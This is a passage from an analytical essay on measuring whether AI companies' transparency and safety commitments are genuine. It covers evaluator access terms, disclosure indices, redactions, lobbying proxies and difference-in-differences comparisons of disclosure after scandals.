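| Commitment | Outsiders gain rights that the company can't take back | Contracts, evaluators' terms | The company must approve what they publish | A law already required the access |
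| Commitment | Breaking the promise brings a penalty | Statutes, contracts, court records | A known breach goes unpunished | Nobody has paid a penalty because nobody could detect a breach |
| Commitment | The company keeps the promise when it is costly | Release dates, lost contracts, securities filings | The company rewrites the promise just before it would bind | A delay had technical causes |
| Secrecy | The company withholds something it used to publish | Archived web pages, the Transparency Index | It drops items nobody minds just as often | Researchers changed the question |
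| Secrecy | Redactions increase | Evaluators' reports, rulings on sealed documents | A judge or evaluator finds that they protect real trade secrets | Evaluators saw more, so there was more to remove |
| Secrecy | Internal documents contradict public ones | Court exhibits, whistleblowers | Companies that nobody dislikes have similar gaps | Lawyers chose the worst passages |
| Capture | A bill shares wording with a company's draft | Legislative records, leaked drafts | The shared passages make the bill stricter | Both copied an earlier law |
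| Capture | The regulator's enforcement budget shrinks after lobbying | Budgets, staff numbers, inspections | Unrelated agencies lose as much | The government was cutting everything |
| Capture | Political spending becomes harder to trace | Election and lobbying records | Well-liked companies make the same change | There were more bills to lobby on |
| Capture | Staff move between the company and its regulator | Job histories, ethics disclosures | Former company staff are as strict as their colleagues | Few other people understand the technology |

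The most convincing sign of commitment is a promise that a company keeps despite serious harm to itself, because this is the hardest sign to fake. Anthropic's refusal to drop its military limits is an example. In the same week, however, Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment when a threshold in the old policy was about to matter, which is strong evidence against the commitment hypothesis.

Outsiders' rights are easier to track from year to year. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published post. Under the terms OpenAI announced in November, METR publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information. The new terms are an improvement on paper, although the two projects were different kinds of work. The next step is to count how often OpenAI uses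 the powers it kept.

It also matters whether a company changes anything after outsiders criticise it. In May, after examining part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to update the public version and promised to publish a further review if other changes affected its opinion. Comparing the original with any updated version would give better evidence than the company's own account of its motives. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company invites outside experts partly to "foster trust", which fits the commitment hypothesis, but a company trying to head off a law would probably say the same.

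### Counting what companies withhold

Counting published items gives a vague item the same weight as a useful one. For example, a simple count would give Google, OpenAI and Anthropic one point each for their disclosures under California's training data law. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares how the companies responded when the law took effect. Google posted a brief statement that covers its generative AI services from Search to YouTube, and OpenAI's summary was also vague. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every topic the law lists. According to the paper, none of the three disclosures was specific enough to guarantee protection of personal data or copyright.

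A study could grade the answers instead. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), which examines what companies tell public bodies about the AI they sell, uses a three-point scale for answers about training data. One seller got the lowest mark for saying that it had collected its data legally and exceeded industry standards, without saying what the data were. Another got the top mark for explaining that it trained on a random sample of text from free, non-business accounts after removing identifying details. A company that moves from the second kind of answer to the first has become more secretive, even if it publishes the same number of items.

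Counts are also less precise than they look. For the 2025 Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues had people and an AI agent search separately for what six companies had published. On average, the people missed relevant information on 13 of the 100 questions per company, and the agent missed it on eight. Wan and colleagues combined the two sets of findings, but a researcher who relied on one search could easily overlook a web page and conclude that the company had withdrawn it.

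Some companies apparently kept quiet about their security because nobody had asked in the right form, rather than because they refused to disclose it. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing to show that they protected model weights. A year later, 8 of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index, which covers a different list of companies, disclosed some of their security measures. Wan and colleagues say their project prompted some of these disclosures.

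Redactions raise a similar problem. For its March review of a report on sabotage risks, METR (2026) saw Anthropic's unredacted text and discussed the redactions in the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions five passages that Anthropic had removed from the February risk report. METR's November assessment was much more heavily redacted, but METR also had far more access by then, so the increase doesn't necessarily show a steep rise in secrecy. Evaluators could make the comparison fairer by giving the reason for each redaction and saying whether it affected what readers could check.

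### Measuring political influence

Untraceable spending is hard to measure, so Shanor and colleagues used a proxy. They divided a company's political action committee donations, which have named recipients, by the sum of those donations and its lobbying costs. Among large American companies between 1999 and 2009, this share was about 25% higher for companies with reputations one standard deviation above average than for those one standard deviation below.

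The proxy seems to track secrecy. In 2011 a list of secret corporate donors to the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model laws, became public by accident. The traceable share was 50% lower for companies on the list than for other companies. But the proxy can also fall when a company has hidden nothing new. Suppose a lab gives $300,000 through its committee and spends $1.2 million on lobbying, so that 20% of its spending is traceable. If Congress then takes up several AI bills and the lab's lobbying costs rise to $2.7 million, the share falls to 10%. The proxy would also leave out the money AI companies now give to super PACs, which disclose their donors.

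Software can search a bill for long passages it shares with a company's draft, ignoring standard legal phrases. New York's RAISE Act would be a good test. Hochul wanted it to resemble California's law, which Anthropic had endorsed, so a match with Anthropic's proposals might only mean that New York had copied California. The researcher would need to know which text came first and whether the shared passages weakened the bill.

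Enforcement budgets and staff moves will take longer to become useful evidence about AI, because the new state laws have little enforcement history and only a few people have worked for both regulators and AI companies. Budgets are probably the better sign to start with, since a law that requires safety reports is worth much less if no official has time to read them. They should be measured per company or per report the regulator has to cover, because a flat budget amounts to a cut if the industry doubles.

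### Signs that fit two outcomes

When a company supports a mild law, it may be making its own promises harder to break, or it may be trying to prevent a stricter law. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits both interpretations. The best evidence is what the company does when a stricter bill has a chance of passing. Commitment becomes more likely if the company supports that bill, or keeps asking for stronger rules after the mild one passes. Capture becomes more likely if it cites the mild law as a reason to reject the stricter one. According to Amodei, Anthropic pushed for stronger state laws after SB 53, but it later circulated a draft that would have overridden parts of such laws.

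Opening a lab to evaluators is similarly ambiguous, because it gives outsiders information but might also persuade legislators that they needn't act. The lab's position on making the same access compulsory would help clarify its motives. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily but opposes any requirement to do so wants to keep the option of sending them away.

A shift from open donations to lobbying can be consistent with both secrecy and capture, but only a change in policy could meet the standard for capture.

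### Separating hostility from competition and lawsuits

A single event often brings public anger, lawsuits and commercial worries. When people learn that a lab copied pirated books, authors sue, readers complain and competitors find out which data the lab valued. If the lab then publishes less about its data, any of these could be the reason.

One approach is to compare different kinds of information within the same company.

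| Information | Useful to competitors? | Upsetting to the public? | Useful to people suing over copyright? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact mix of topics in the training text | Yes | Hardly | Somewhat |
| Water used to train the model | A little | Yes | No |
| Whether staff read users' chats | No | Yes | No |
| Titles of copied books | A little | Yes | Yes |

A company worried mainly about competitors would probably guard the mix of topics and have little objection to publishing its water use. If it fears the public, it would probably do the opposite. If it is worried mainly about lawsuits, it would probably hide the book titles and become more open once the cases end.

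Changes in disclosure are more informative than present levels, because most companies withhold nearly everything on this list that the Transparency Index covers. Ten of the 13 companies, for example, published nothing important about the environmental impact of building their models. AI21 Labs published its training energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. It sells to businesses rather than consumers, so fear of the public isn't the obvious explanation. It also stopped publishing how much computing power it had used, which competitors would like to know and anyone could roughly estimate from the energy figure.

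Settlements can help test whether a company is silent because of lawsuits. Anthropic's settlement covers its past copying of the listed books. If lawsuits were the main reason for its silence, it should now be more willing to discuss those books, while a company that feared embarrassment would stay quiet. The test is imperfect because the settlement left out claims over Claude's output, and other copyright owners can still sue.

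It is uncertain even whether legal risk makes a company disclose more or less. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2024) discuss an earlier theoretical result in which managers may rationally disclose less if a court announces that it will award higher damages for hiding bad news from shareholders. Copyright cases work differently because the published information may itself help the other side. A researcher therefore shouldn't assume that more legal risk always has the same effect and subtract that effect.

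### An invented scandal at one lab

Suppose two labs each publish 20 items about their models, such as data sources and test results. A data scandal hits Lab A. A year later Lab A publishes 14 items and Lab B publishes 18. A simple before-and-after comparison would blame the scandal for all six items that Lab A dropped. But Lab B dropped two without a scandal of its own, perhaps because competition had increased, so a better estimate subtracts its change:

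(14 − 20) − (18 − 20) = −6 − (−2) = −4.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It relies on Lab B showing what would have happened to Lab A without the scandal.

The method fails if the scandal also frightened Lab B. Its managers might have read the headlines and removed two items before anyone asked about them. In that case, both labs would have stayed at 20 without the scandal, and the true effect on Lab A would be −6. The method subtracts Lab B's two removals as if they were part of an ordinary trend, so its estimate is too small.

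The error can also go the other way. Lab B might try to look trustworthy while its competitor is in trouble. Suppose competition would have cut both labs to 16 items, but Lab B published 18 to attract Lab A's customers. The scandal then reduced Lab A's count by only two, because the count would have dropped by four anyway. In general, if the scandal changes Lab B's count by *s*, the true effect on Lab A is −4 + *s*. The data give −4 whatever the value of *s*, so they can't be used to determine *s*.

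Research on shareholder campaigns suggests that *s* is rarely zero. *The Effects of Hedge Fund Interventions on Strategic Firm Behavior* finds that companies targeted by activist hedge funds issued fewer forecasts containing bad news, especially when the funds threatened them more. By contrast, companies that only saw a competitor targeted increased their earnings guidance by 28% within a quarter of the campaign's announcement, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Shareholder Activism and Voluntary Disclosure* (2015). AI labs might not react in the same way, because investors want different things than authors or users do, but anyone using a competitor as the comparison should still expect it to react somehow.

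### Better comparisons

A study of fracking (pumping fluid underground to release oil and gas) shows how to handle this problem. From about 2010, US states began, at different times, to require operators to disclose the location of each new well and the chemicals in the fluid. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, compared rivers and streams in areas with fracking to those in nearby areas without it, before and after each state's rule. They used 325,351 water measurements from 2,209 areas and looked for four salts that fracking wastewater contains in high concentrations. Salt levels fell by 9% to 14% after the rules took effect, although the result for one salt was generally not statistically significant.

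Polluted water can flow into a comparison area, much as a scandal can spread to another lab. If fracking becomes cleaner, water in the comparison area also improves, which makes the estimated effect too small. The researchers repeated the analysis using comparison areas on higher ground, which were probably upstream. The estimated effects were slightly larger, as expected.

They also checked outcomes that the rules shouldn't have changed. Measures of water quality unrelated to fracking did not improve in the same way, and neither did water in areas that had only conventional wells, which the rules didn't cover. A study of AI labs could similarly check whether a data scandal appears to change information that nobody would hide because of it, such as the list of countries where a product is available.

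The fracking study also bears on whether public pressure can reduce hazards people can't see. Few residents could detect these salts without instruments. After the rules took effect, local newspapers reported more on fracking's environmental effects, anti-fracking groups gained volunteers and protests increased. The water improved more in counties that had a local newspaper or environmental group. The information the law required seems to have given people something to organise around, and operators responded by spilling less wastewater.

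Comparing countries or states in this way is much harder for AI because a lab usually publishes one set of documents that anyone can read, whereas a well is in one state. Britain doesn't require AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they use. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) cites a government survey in which 22% of artists said companies had trained AI on their work and 63% were unsure. It is hard to compare British artists with artists in the EU, where companies must publish summaries of their training data, because British artists can read those summaries too. It would be better to study things that differ from place to place, such as how a company handles objections from users, or small developers that sell in only one market.

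Companies also choose which rules to accept. Those that signed the EU's code of practice, including xAI, which signed only part of it, scored 11.2 points higher on the Transparency Index than those that didn't. Wan and colleagues don't think the code had made companies more open yet, so more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

Comparing consumer companies with business-only ones looks more promising, because public anger should matter more to a company that sells to the public. The Index allows a rough version of this comparison. Of the four business-only companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, IBM gained 31 points, Writer gained 16, Amazon lost two and AI21 Labs fell slightly. All five companies with consumer products (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI) lost points, with an average loss of 18. Two of the five had written their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025,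 which tends to lower a score. Without those two, the average loss is still 16 points.

We would expect this pattern if public hostility made companies more secretive, but other explanations fit too. The consumer companies include most of the frontier labs, which compete hardest and face some of the largest copyright cases. Business customers may also have demanded more information from IBM and Writer, which would widen the gap even if the consumer companies hadn't changed. And the Index counts Amazon as business-only because of how it offers its AI models, although millions of consumers know the company and could be angry with it.

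A stronger study would combine these approaches by following consumer and business-only companies through several data scandals and comparing information that would upset the public with information that only competitors want. The researchers would publish their list of items before the next scandal, so that they couldn't pick the ones that supported their theory. No published study appears to have done this for AI companies' data practices.

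The small number of frontier labs will limit any such study. If a scandal hits one of six similar labs and that lab then makes the largest cut in what it publishes, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 6. If three unrelated scandals were each followed by the largest cut at the affected lab, the probability would be 1 in 216.
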